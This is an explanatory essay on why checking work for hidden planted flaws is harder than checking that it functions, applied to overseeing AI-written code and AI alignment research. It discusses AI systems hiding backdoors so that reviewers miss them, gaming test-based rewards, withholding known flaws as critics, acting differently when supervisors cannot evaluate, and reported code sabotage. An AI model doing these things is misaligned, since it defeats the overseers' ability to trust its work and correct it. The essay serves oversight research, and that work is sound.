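# Checking for desired properties versus checking for the absence of hidden flaws

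## What the two checks ask, and why the difference matters for AI

Someone who receives work from a person or a machine, such as a program, a research result or a trained AI model, can check it in two ways. A functional check examines whether the work does what the recipient wanted, and an absence check examines whether it is free of hidden flaws. Hidden flaws are defects that do harm under some condition but do not show in ordinary use or on a normal reading. A program can pass a functional check in minutes even when nobody can say with confidence that it has no hidden flaws. The gap is widest when the program's maker hid a flaw on purpose. Security engineers have dealt with this gap for decades, and it now matters for AI because companies accept large amounts of code from AI systems that they may not be able to trust.

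### A login routine with a secret password

Take a login routine, the small part of a program that decides whether to let a user in. It compares what the user typed with the password on record for that username. In outline, this one works as follows:

```
login(username, password):
    if password matches the one on record for username: accept
    if password is "open-7731": accept
    otherwise: reject
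```

A tester creates an account for a user called Ana. The login routine accepts Ana's password and rejects the same password with a letter missing, an empty line, and a different user's password. It would also handle fifty more cases like these correctly. It is still unsafe, because anybody who types "open-7731" gets into any account on the system. The tests would reveal this only if the tester happened to type that exact string, and there are far too many possible strings to try them all.

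In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a real version of this flaw that he had planted himself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Whenever the altered compiler recognised the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted either the proper password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed the change, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source and put both alterations back in. He could then delete both from the source. Someone could read the complete source of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a login program that let Thompson in as any user.

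A commercial product, Juniper Networks' NetScreen firewall, also contained a secret password. The security company Rapid7 (2015) analysed the firewall software and found an extra comparison that the corrected version lacked. The password, `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`, looks to a programmer like a template for printing a debugging message, and the software contained many of those. Rapid7 presumed that whoever planted the password chose it for that reason. The password gave an attacker the highest privileges on the device. Rapid7 wrote that it worked with any username, but SecurityWeek wrote that the username had to be valid.

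SecurityWeek also reported that the firm Fox-IT needed only six hours to find the password. But the outside analysts already knew there was a flaw, and Rapid7's HD Moore found it by comparing the faulty version with the fixed one. Someone checking an ordinary delivery of code has a harder task, with no such warning and no clean copy for comparison.

### The terms, on the example

A *desired property* is something the person who requested the work wants it to do. The login routine should accept Ana's password and refuse a wrong one. The line with "open-7731" is a hidden flaw. It is easy to see in a four-line outline, but in a real program it would sit among thousands of other lines or, as in Thompson's case, outside the source altogether. It is a *planted flaw* if the programmer added it in order to get in later, and an *accidental flaw* if the programmer added it to save typing during tests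 and then forgot to remove it. The code may be identical in both cases. Thompson drew the same distinction for his compiler, saying that the alteration would be called a bug if it were unintended, but that it should be called a "Trojan horse" because he had intended it.

A *backdoor* is a planted flaw that gives anyone who knows about it a secret way to change what a system does. The *trigger* is the input or condition that activates the backdoor, here a string of nine characters. The forgotten test password is not a backdoor by this definition, because nobody planted it as a flaw, but a burglar who learned of it could use it in the same way.

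A *specification* is a statement of what the work must do. It is complete if it settles every behaviour that matters and partial if it leaves some open. "Users can log in with their password, and the twenty wrong passwords on the attached list do not work" is a partial specification, and the routine with the secret string satisfies it. "Accept if and only if the password matches the one on record" is much better because it rules out the secret string, but it is still partial. A routine could accept and reject passwords perfectly while sending them all to a stranger, so a complete specification would also have to cover what the routine stores and sends.

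If the client's specification is complete, it includes the absence of a secret password, and any hidden flaw is a failure to meet the specification. This makes the two checks more similar, but someone still has to establish that the routine meets the specification for every input. Fifty successful attempts establish this only for the fifty inputs tried.

### Typical use and the worst case

Ana judges the routine by how it behaves when she uses it. If it worked on ten mornings, she can expect it to work on the eleventh, because the eleventh login will be much like the others. She can learn a lot about how well it works from a few tests, because they sample the behavior she cares about. She can also tolerate some failures. If the routine refused one correct password in ten thousand, she would just type it again.

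People who rely on the routine to keep strangers out judge it by its worst case, meaning how it behaves on whichever input does the most damage. The average hardly matters to them, because a single string that opens every account destroys nearly all of the routine's value, no matter how rarely anyone types it.

The two standards can differ greatly, as a rough calculation shows. The expected harm from a flaw is the probability *p* that somebody triggers it, multiplied by the damage *D* that follows. Among ordinary users, *p* depends on what people happen to type. If one typed password in a trillion matched the secret string by chance, a system with a million logins a day would get a match about once in 2,700 years, and the expected harm in any one year would be small even if *D* were very large. Once somebody knows the trigger and wants to get in, *p* is close to 1, and ordinary use would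 not reveal this.

In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) described ordinary programming as hammering away at a problem until the computer does what it should. He wrote that making a program reliable is much harder because it must also withstand random errors and mistakes, and he called this setting "Murphy's computer". For the problems of security engineers, he used the phrase "programming Satan's computer", borrowed from the researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. Security engineers face an opponent who looks for the place where the damage is greatest, while random errors fall anywhere, often where they do little damage or where testing will soon reveal them.

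Applying the worst-case standard to many programs would be a waste of effort. A script that sorts holiday photographs can fail on odd file names without much loss. But it deserves more suspicion if it has permission to read every file on the computer, because the standard is concerned with the damage a program could do, which depends on what it can access.

### Code from AI systems

AI systems now write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure is self-reported and advertises a coding tool that Anthropic sells. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de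 Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not make clear how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic also acknowledges that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.

The engineers spend more time directing and reviewing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. For AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Human attention is therefore scarce at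 the stage where a check for the absence of hidden flaws would have to happen.

Much of what companies measure at that stage is function. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. To measure whether code works, Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without the user having to correct anything. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% did in May 2026. A session that produced the login routine with the secret string would count as a success, since Ana can log in and the user has nothing to correct. A well-disguised version would also meet the standard for readability.

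Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai no longer considers the share of code written by AI meaningful and prefers other measures. He said that in the four weeks after Google introduced its coding agent Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks (reversals of earlier changes) fell by about a third. Fewer rollbacks are decent evidence that the code works, although four weeks is a short time and other causes may have contributed. But engineers reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it, and they would probably not notice a secret password in the code until somebody used it.

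Anthropic runs something closer to an absence check. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. The company found in retrospect that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site, which is useful but leaves most of them uncaught. The bugs in that sample had all caused incidents already, so it excludes flaws that nobody has triggered yet.

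The same difficulty arises earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model. Suppose it scores two login routines, one with the secret string and one without, by the share of tests each passes. Both score 100%, so training does not favor the routine without the string.

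Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argued that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do that task. He says the best tasks for this are those where people agree on what a good solution is and can check many solutions quickly, with scores that track quality closely and allow ranking. One of his examples of easy verification is a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see working. Whether checking is generally easier than producing is disputed, and the layperson in this example checks only that the site functions. Checking for the absence of hidden flaws meets Wei's criteria poorly, especially speed and how closely the score tracks quality, because a reviewer who reports no flaws may have read clean code or may have missed something. Wei adds that people can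 make verification easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing tests with ample coverage, but that helps only with behaviour that somebody thought to test.

If Wei is right, AI systems should become very good at writing code that works before they become dependable at writing code free of hidden flaws. He supports this claim with examples rather than an experiment, so it is only a reasonable expectation. The claim also doesn't imply that training on test scores creates backdoors, since adding a secret password takes extra effort and doesn't raise the score. But if a system has some other source of such flaws, training on the score will not remove them.

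### Three kinds of maker

An honest maker gains nothing from a mistake like the forgotten test password. Such mistakes tend to occur where the work is difficult or the maker is careless, regardless of what a reviewer will look at. Ordinary testing therefore finds many of them, and the number found gives some idea of how many remain.

A maker rewarded only for passing a check has no reason to care about anything the check doesn't cover. Suppose a programmer gets paid, or an AI system gets its score, when a login routine passes a fixed list of tests. One easy way to pass is to write a routine that recognises the usernames and passwords on the list, gives the expected replies, and lets everybody else in. The maker didn't intend to help intruders, but the pressure to pass removes only the flaws that the tests can detect. A perfect score from this maker is therefore weaker evidence that the routine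 is secure than the same score from an honest maker.

A maker who hides a flaw on purpose picks the blind spot in advance, disguises the flaw from readers, and knows what triggers it. The flaw is often made to look like an honest mistake. *2014 Winners* (Craver, 2015) reviews the entries to the Underhanded C Contest, a competition in writing harmful code that looks innocent. In Lena Olson's entry, a number that should represent half a second has an extra zero, which a reader might overlook or attribute to carelessness. Even a reviewer who finds such a flaw may be unable to tell from the code whether it was deliberate.

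Results from reviewing one kind of maker's work don't apply well to another's. A reviewer who catches nine in ten honest mistakes may catch far fewer planted flaws, because whoever planted them designed them to get past a reviewer.

An AI system could fit any of these descriptions. There is some evidence for the deliberate case, since the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* lists code sabotage among the behaviours that advanced AI systems have shown in controlled tests. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is a poor guide to how often an AI system would hide a flaw in ordinary work.

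## The dispute over whether checking work is easier than producing it

Many plans for supervising AI systems assume that people can check work they could not have produced themselves, or could have produced only slowly. If so, a company can let AI systems write its code or do its research and have its employees check the results. Supporters usually say that "verification is easier than generation", and they cite many everyday examples. Opponents reply that those examples come from tasks where checking happens to be easy. Part of the dispute comes from confusing functional checks with absence checks, but some of it is a real disagreement about facts.

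### The optimistic claim

One of Wei's examples is a Sudoku puzzle. Solving one means trying many numbers against the rules, while checking a finished grid is trivial. The check is complete because the rules cover everything that matters about the grid and the checker can see all 81 squares. But a tester who tries out the login routine that contains the secret password never sees all of its behaviour.

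Wei does not claim that every task is, like Sudoku, easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Sometimes checking takes far longer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Delivered code is more like the diet than the Sudoku, because any harm may appear late or only in a few cases.

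Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, based a research plan on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed building an AI system that could produce most research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Humans would evaluate the results and discard whatever they could not evaluate rigorously.

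Leike's evidence that checking is easier comes from many areas of life. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge their staff in much less time than the staff spend working. He also mentions an exception, the market for nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot tell whether a supplement contains what the label claims, because that takes laboratory equipment, so poor products are common.

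Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he considers very high. That rate is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both committees may miss the same well-hidden error.

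Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would be stuck too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else to use the solution. This is a fair point about research by honest people. But readers who accept a paper rely on its mistakes being accidental, which they cannot do when a researcher plants flaws.

Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that checking is easier. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He adds that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For instance, somebody who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model, and a reviewer who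 doesn't know about this trick would miss the flaw in the training code. When code might be too dangerous to run before review, he says that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He cites Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of analysing programs.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth's post attacking the slogan. Christiano thinks most people believe the slogan because of everyday experience rather than mathematics. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and he can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. In all these cases people delegate work, as they would to an AI system. He is therefore claiming that people can get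 useful work from others with less effort than doing it themselves, not that anyone can check everything.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth, who also works on alignment, starts from the halting problem in computer science. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Nobody knows whether some very short programs halt. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It halts only if such a number exists, and since the eighteenth century mathematicians have neither found one nor proved that there are none.

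In Wentworth's view, the slogan gets its credibility from a part of computer science where checking is easy by definition. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check reasonably fast. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, and for these problems checking a solution is easier than finding one. But because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, Wentworth concludes that the theory supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

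Several people who replied to the post thought the halting comparison was unfair, because the writer can choose one program, as simple as he likes, while the checker has to handle any program. Christiano compared the situation to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do that by pouring a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments. He would ask for a taller pile rather than measure that one.

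The comparison is uneven, but people who receive code from strangers are in the checker's position. A programmer who wants a login routine without a secret password can write a few plain lines and be fairly sure of them, while a client who receives a routine has to check whatever its maker chose to write. Wentworth made much the same point in his answer to Christiano, arguing that checking gets hard when a claim covers all possible inputs and when an adversary may be choosing the work to fool the checker. Both conditions apply when somebody looks for a planted flaw.

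Wentworth later wrote *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* to explain why he and Christiano disagree more broadly about AI. He believes most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix defects that buyers overlook. He says Christiano regards such cases as exceptions. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI systems to usually be bad in similarly unnoticed ways, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for.

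The manufacturer in this story resembles a maker rewarded only for passing a check, and it need not be malicious. But the story is based mostly on impressions. One commenter on the post reported the opposite experience, mostly finding clever features when learning more about popular products. No one in the discussion offered a survey of products that could settle the disagreement, and doing one would take a lot of work because it would mean researching many products in depth.

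Other critics of Leike's plan worry that people accept informal arguments too readily when the arguments look good and their flaws are hidden, as happened many times in philosophy and cryptography. Some support this with a counting argument. If 2^200 possible research proposals would look good to a reviewer and only 2^100 of those are correct, a system that picks at random among the good-looking proposals will almost never pick a correct one.

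Defenders reply that the same count would imply that human researchers don't produce sound work, when in fact they do. This is a good reply, but human work is sound because researchers mostly try to be right. Their proposals are therefore far from a random pick among the persuasive ones, and the reviewer benefits from this without having to check for it. A reviewer loses this benefit when the maker only wants to look good, and is even worse off when the maker wants to get a flaw through.

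### How the replies fare against a planted flaw

Christiano rejects programs that nobody can judge. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he cannot follow, he asks for another. This rule is useful because anyone who wants to hide a flaw must hide it in code that is easy to read.

But a reviewer can only send back code that seems unclear. A commenter under Wentworth's later post distinguishes work that leaves the reviewer unsure from work that the reviewer confidently misreads, and regards only the second as risky. The commenter expects such misreadings to be rare with a good reviewer. That may be right for accidental flaws, but someone planting a flaw is trying to cause a misreading. The secret password in Juniper's firewall looked like one of the software's many debugging templates, and the extra zero in Lena Olson's contest entry was in a legible number, so neither would give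 a reviewer a reason to ask for a clearer version.

A stricter form of the rule requires a proof along with the program. A simple program can check a formal proof line by line, so a disguise that relies on a human misreading would fail. But the proof covers only what the specification covers. In the same discussion, Wentworth imagines outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large piece of code. He says that specifying precisely what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing it, and he expects that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

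Another answer is that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. One reader of Wentworth's post thinks it shows only that making a simple thing is easier than checking all possible things, and that Christiano is comparing making and checking at the same level of complexity. If so, bad keyboards are weak evidence against Christiano, since the buyer who missed the defects would have found it much harder to build a better keyboard.

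The distinction is sound, and it defends the claim that checking is easier than producing when the check is for function. It does not defend the claim for planted flaws, which tend to be harder to rule out than the work is to produce. Christiano himself accepts that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. Suppose a team could write a payment system in 100 hours, or get one from an outside contractor and test in 10 hours that payments go through. Outsourcing saves the team 90 hours if that test is enough, but if ruling out a planted flaw takes another 300 hours, the team should write the system itself.

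Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how much a check has to catch. Wentworth says reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If missing one were punishable by death, he thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

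A small calculation shows what that standard would achieve. Suppose reviewers have a 30% chance of finding each planted flaw, independently of the others. A maker who plants ten flaws has about a 97% chance of being caught at least once, but on average between two and three flaws get through before the first catch. An employer who can dismiss the culprit and repair the damage might accept that, but it would be unacceptable for software in which a single flaw could do irreparable harm. The calculation also overstates the reviewers' success, because a maker who knows their habits will choose flaws that they catch less often.

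### AI critics

Both optimists also propose having AI systems look for the flaws. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it. If a second model identified a suspicious line and an input that makes it fail, they could check that claim much more easily than they could have found the bug. Christiano makes the same argument about security. He says it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a problem, but quite easy in practice to confirm a correct report of one.

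This works very well for the login routine. Once a critic reports that "open-7731" opens any account, anyone can test this by typing the string. The critic does the difficult part, the search, and the human's part becomes almost as easy as a functional check.

But a critic's silence is harder to interpret. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post pointed out that fixing one reported problem after another never establishes that none remain. A critic may miss a flaw, as a human reviewer might, or it may find one and not mention it. To look for flaws that a model detects but doesn't report, Leike compares how well the model can tell good work from flawed work with how well its written critiques point out the flaws. In 2022 he called the gap surprisingly small, but he was worried that it did not shrink in larger models.

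If the writer and the critic are copies of one model, or closely related models, they may share blind spots. A comment under Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field relying on a single model would lose much of this self-correction.

Confirming a report can be difficult too. In his talk, Leike discussed a bug that shows up only in a complicated test, which people need another assistant to check. He imagined levels of assistance, with each assistant helping people supervise a more capable one. People would have to know when to trust an assistant, and he said he did not know how they would. An AI system might recognise before its supervisors did that they could not evaluate a task, and behave differently on it.

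### Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

Debate between AI systems is a more structured version of the proposal. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so a debater's failure to object is better evidence that an argument is sound than a lone critic's would be. For long arguments, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to contest. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

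The method assumes that the honest debater can find the bad step. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described arguments in which neither debater can. Leike summarises one of its examples, which is about prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number N is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A quick statistical test shows that N is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

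1. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. This amounts to claiming that no number between 2 and the square root of N, which is roughly 10^300, divides it.
2. As an argument, the dishonest debater cuts this range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The logic is valid, because N would be prime if all ten claims were true.
3. The honest debater has run the test and knows that one of the ten claims must be false, but has no idea which. The dishonest debater doesn't know either.
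4. The honest debater has to contest one of them and guesses. The dishonest debater cuts that part into ten again, and they continue in the same way.
5. After about 300 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge divides N by it. Unless the honest debater has guessed correctly every time, the number does not divide N, and the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

The honest debater could say that the argument must contain an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge cannot tell which claim is true. The bad argument took little effort to make, but refuting it would require a computation that nobody can carry out.

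Leike's response is that people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. He thinks the case is harder when a model has a reliable hunch it cannot support. Suppose a model writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, without evidence that it is. An assistant can point out the gap, and people can reject the code whether or not the hunch was right. This applies Christiano's rule of sending things back, with an AI system helping to find what is missing. As a result, people will reject good code and may have to run slower code instead. The approach also helps only when the assistant notices the gap.

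Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed different rules, under which the honest side does not have to find the bad step. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a smaller claim and argue that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the prime number example, an honest estimator that can determine only that one of the ten parts contains a divisor could give each claim a probability of 90%. A prover that cannot locate the divisor cannot reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong. The estimates also fall far short of establishing that all ten claims are true, so the dishonest argument fails.

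Their main result is that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change its conclusion. The result is mathematical and assumes that the debaters play well, so it leaves open whether training would produce such debaters.

The stability condition looks hard to meet when checking for the absence of flaws. Suppose the argument for a program's safety is that each of its 10,000 parts is free of planted flaws. If the estimated probability of a flaw is 0.01 percentage points too low for every part, the expected number of flaws in the program is too low by one. The verdict could depend on differences this small, which neither debater can defend. An honest prover would need a better argument than going through the parts one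 by one, and for some clean programs there may not be one.

### The factual questions that remain

A commenter replying to Wentworth's halting post suggested splitting the dispute into two claims and guessed that both are true: (1) doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and (2) finding a telling example is harder than confirming it. Wentworth relies mainly on the first claim, and Christiano on the second. This reading resolves much of their disagreement but leaves several questions of fact open.

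Christiano and Wentworth still differ over how hard it is to recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Christiano looked at some results from the underhanded C contest and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly with an explanation. He asked for examples that resist this. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred, and that carrying out the attack can settle a disagreement about software. His argument is stronger for software, because a working attack convinces even people who cannot follow the explanation. In alignment research, there is often no comparable way to test an argument.

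It is also unclear how often a critic would find a planted flaw. Leike suggested measuring this by taking a real piece of work and making a second version with a flaw in it. Researchers would then show each reviewer one version at random, with or without AI help, and record whether the reviewer finds the flaw. The result depends on how well the planted flaws are hidden, and Leike acknowledged that people asked to introduce flaws may choose ones that are easy to find, whereas a maker determined to hide a flaw would not.

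It is also uncertain how long people will be able to understand the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, expects that researchers will be able to read what an automated researcher of human ability does, since it works in their own field. He says that many current methods will no longer work the same way once models act in ways people cannot follow. He also reports little progress on supervising difficult tasks without clear-cut answers, despite much of a year's work. Even if researchers can read the work as he expects, they could understand every line of a program and still overlook a disguised flaw.

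The size of the problem depends on whether AI systems will plant flaws at all. Reviewers in Leike's plan have a much easier job if the systems only make honest mistakes. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* first considers systems that are not actively working against people, and finds that evaluation can go wrong even with these.

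## Why absence is harder to check: logic, testing and probability

Christiano and Wentworth argue mostly from examples, but logic and probability explain much of why their examples support different conclusions. Four things make absence checks hard. A claim of absence covers every input, while a test covers only some. The specification is partial, so the checker can't list everything that must be absent. The maker chooses where a planted flaw goes. And a single missed flaw can do all the harm. The common explanation, that nobody can prove a negative, is wrong.

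### Proving a negative can be easy

Saying that a list of 1,000 numbers is sorted is the same as saying that it has no pair out of order, although the first claim is positive and the second is negative. A computer can check either claim by comparing each number with the next. If all 999 neighbouring pairs are in order, so are all 499,500 possible pairs. The check takes a fraction of a second and proves that no pair is out of order.

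Most claims can be rephrased this way. "Ana can always log in" means there is no morning when she can't. "The routine has no secret password" means it refuses every string except the password on record. Rephrasing doesn't make either claim easier or harder to check.

Checking a claim about a program takes more work than checking a claim about a single list. The claim "this program sorts every list correctly" covers infinitely many lists, so nobody can check them all. Someone who needs only one sorted list can check that list after the program has run, but this doesn't help a client who wants to know in advance that the program will never fail.

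### Some inputs and all inputs

A tester who suspects that the routine has a secret password can prove it by finding one string that opens Ana's account. With unlimited time, the tester could try all strings in order of length and eventually reach "open-7731". But if the routine has no secret password, the search never ends, because there is always a longer string to try.

Real input fields have a maximum length, so the search ends in principle. A two-byte field, which holds two characters in a simple encoding, has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can quickly try them all to show that the field accepts no secret password. An eight-byte field has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

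A reviewer who can see the code does not have to try inputs one by one. If the routine has one line that accepts a matching password and one that rejects everything else, a few sentences of reasoning cover every string. But a result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* rules out a tool that could do this reasoning for every program.

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no general method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The usual proof shows that such a method would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had already proved impossible. For the login routine, the proof works as follows:

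1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker. Given the code of any login routine, it always answers correctly whether "open-7731" opens an account that has a different password.
2. Choose any program A. Write a login routine that accepts the right password and rejects everything else, with one exception. If somebody types "open-7731", the routine first runs A, and if A finishes, it lets the person in.
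3. If A eventually finishes, the string opens the account. If A runs forever, the routine hangs and nobody gets in.
4. The checker's answer about the login routine therefore also settles whether A finishes. Since this would work for every program A, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

If A is Wentworth's search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, certifying the login routine would require solving an open mathematical problem. A sensible client would instead follow Christiano's rule and send the routine back.

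The client can do this because Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. It does not rule out a proof about one program, such as the routine with two plain lines, and Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The theorem also allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove sound. Such a checker never approves a flawed program, but it rejects some sound ones.

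The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them. A client can therefore insist on code written in a form that is easy to reason about.

Rice's theorem applies to desired properties as well as flaws. For example, no general method can decide whether any given program accepts the right password for every user. Functional checks are easier mainly because people usually test only a sample of the program's behaviour.

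*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* applies the theorem to AI. It concludes that no method can decide in general whether a sufficiently powerful AI system is aligned, because alignment concerns what the system does and not its source code. This is correct for all possible systems taken together, but a developer needs to check only the one they built, and can choose a design that is easier to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment is unsolvable, but accepts that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. It says they do make a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use unlikely.

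For today's language models, the number of possible inputs is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. If a model's input and output are both limited in length, it has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But a model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 pieces, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

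### What the specification leaves out

Ana's employer can easily say what a login routine should do. Staff should get in with their own passwords, others should not, and logging in should take no more than a second. A list of everything the routine must not do could go on indefinitely. It must not email the passwords to a stranger, delete the record of who logged in, or cause harm in ways the employer has never heard of.

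For example, a password check can accept and reject exactly the right strings and still leak the password through its timing. Suppose the routine compares the typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It takes slightly longer when more of the leading letters are correct, so an outsider who can measure the time precisely can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack wouldn't look for the flaw, and a routine with the flaw still meets a specification that covers only which passwords to accept.

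*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that discusses the safety standard IEC 61508, explains why the list stays incomplete. What software is intended to do is an informal idea, and although engineers write down as much of it as they can, part of it has to remain informal. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report by a US expert committee, starts from the similar observation that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. It concludes that a useful claim of dependability has to state exactly what it covers.

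The claim "this routine has no flaws" then becomes "this routine has none of the following flaws". The second claim is much easier to check, and for some programs engineers have written specifications that cover a great deal. But it doesn't cover harms missing from the list. That is often tolerable when the maker is honest, because programmers rarely write code that emails passwords to a stranger by mistake. A malicious maker who has seen the list can choose a harm that isn't on it.

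### Random faults and chosen triggers

Random testing works quite well against accidental faults. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 10,000 uses, and a tester runs the program on inputs that resemble ordinary use. Each test has a 99.99% chance of missing the fault. The chance that 30,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. So if 30,000 tests produce no failure, a fault that common is unlikely.

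Statisticians turn this calculation into the *rule of three*: if *n* tests produce no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To derive it, one looks for the failure rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* tests would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty runs of *n* tests would show no failures. The fifty successful attempts on Ana's login routine therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

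Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But depending on the size of the series, the results were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists also use the rule when a side effect doesn't show up in a trial.

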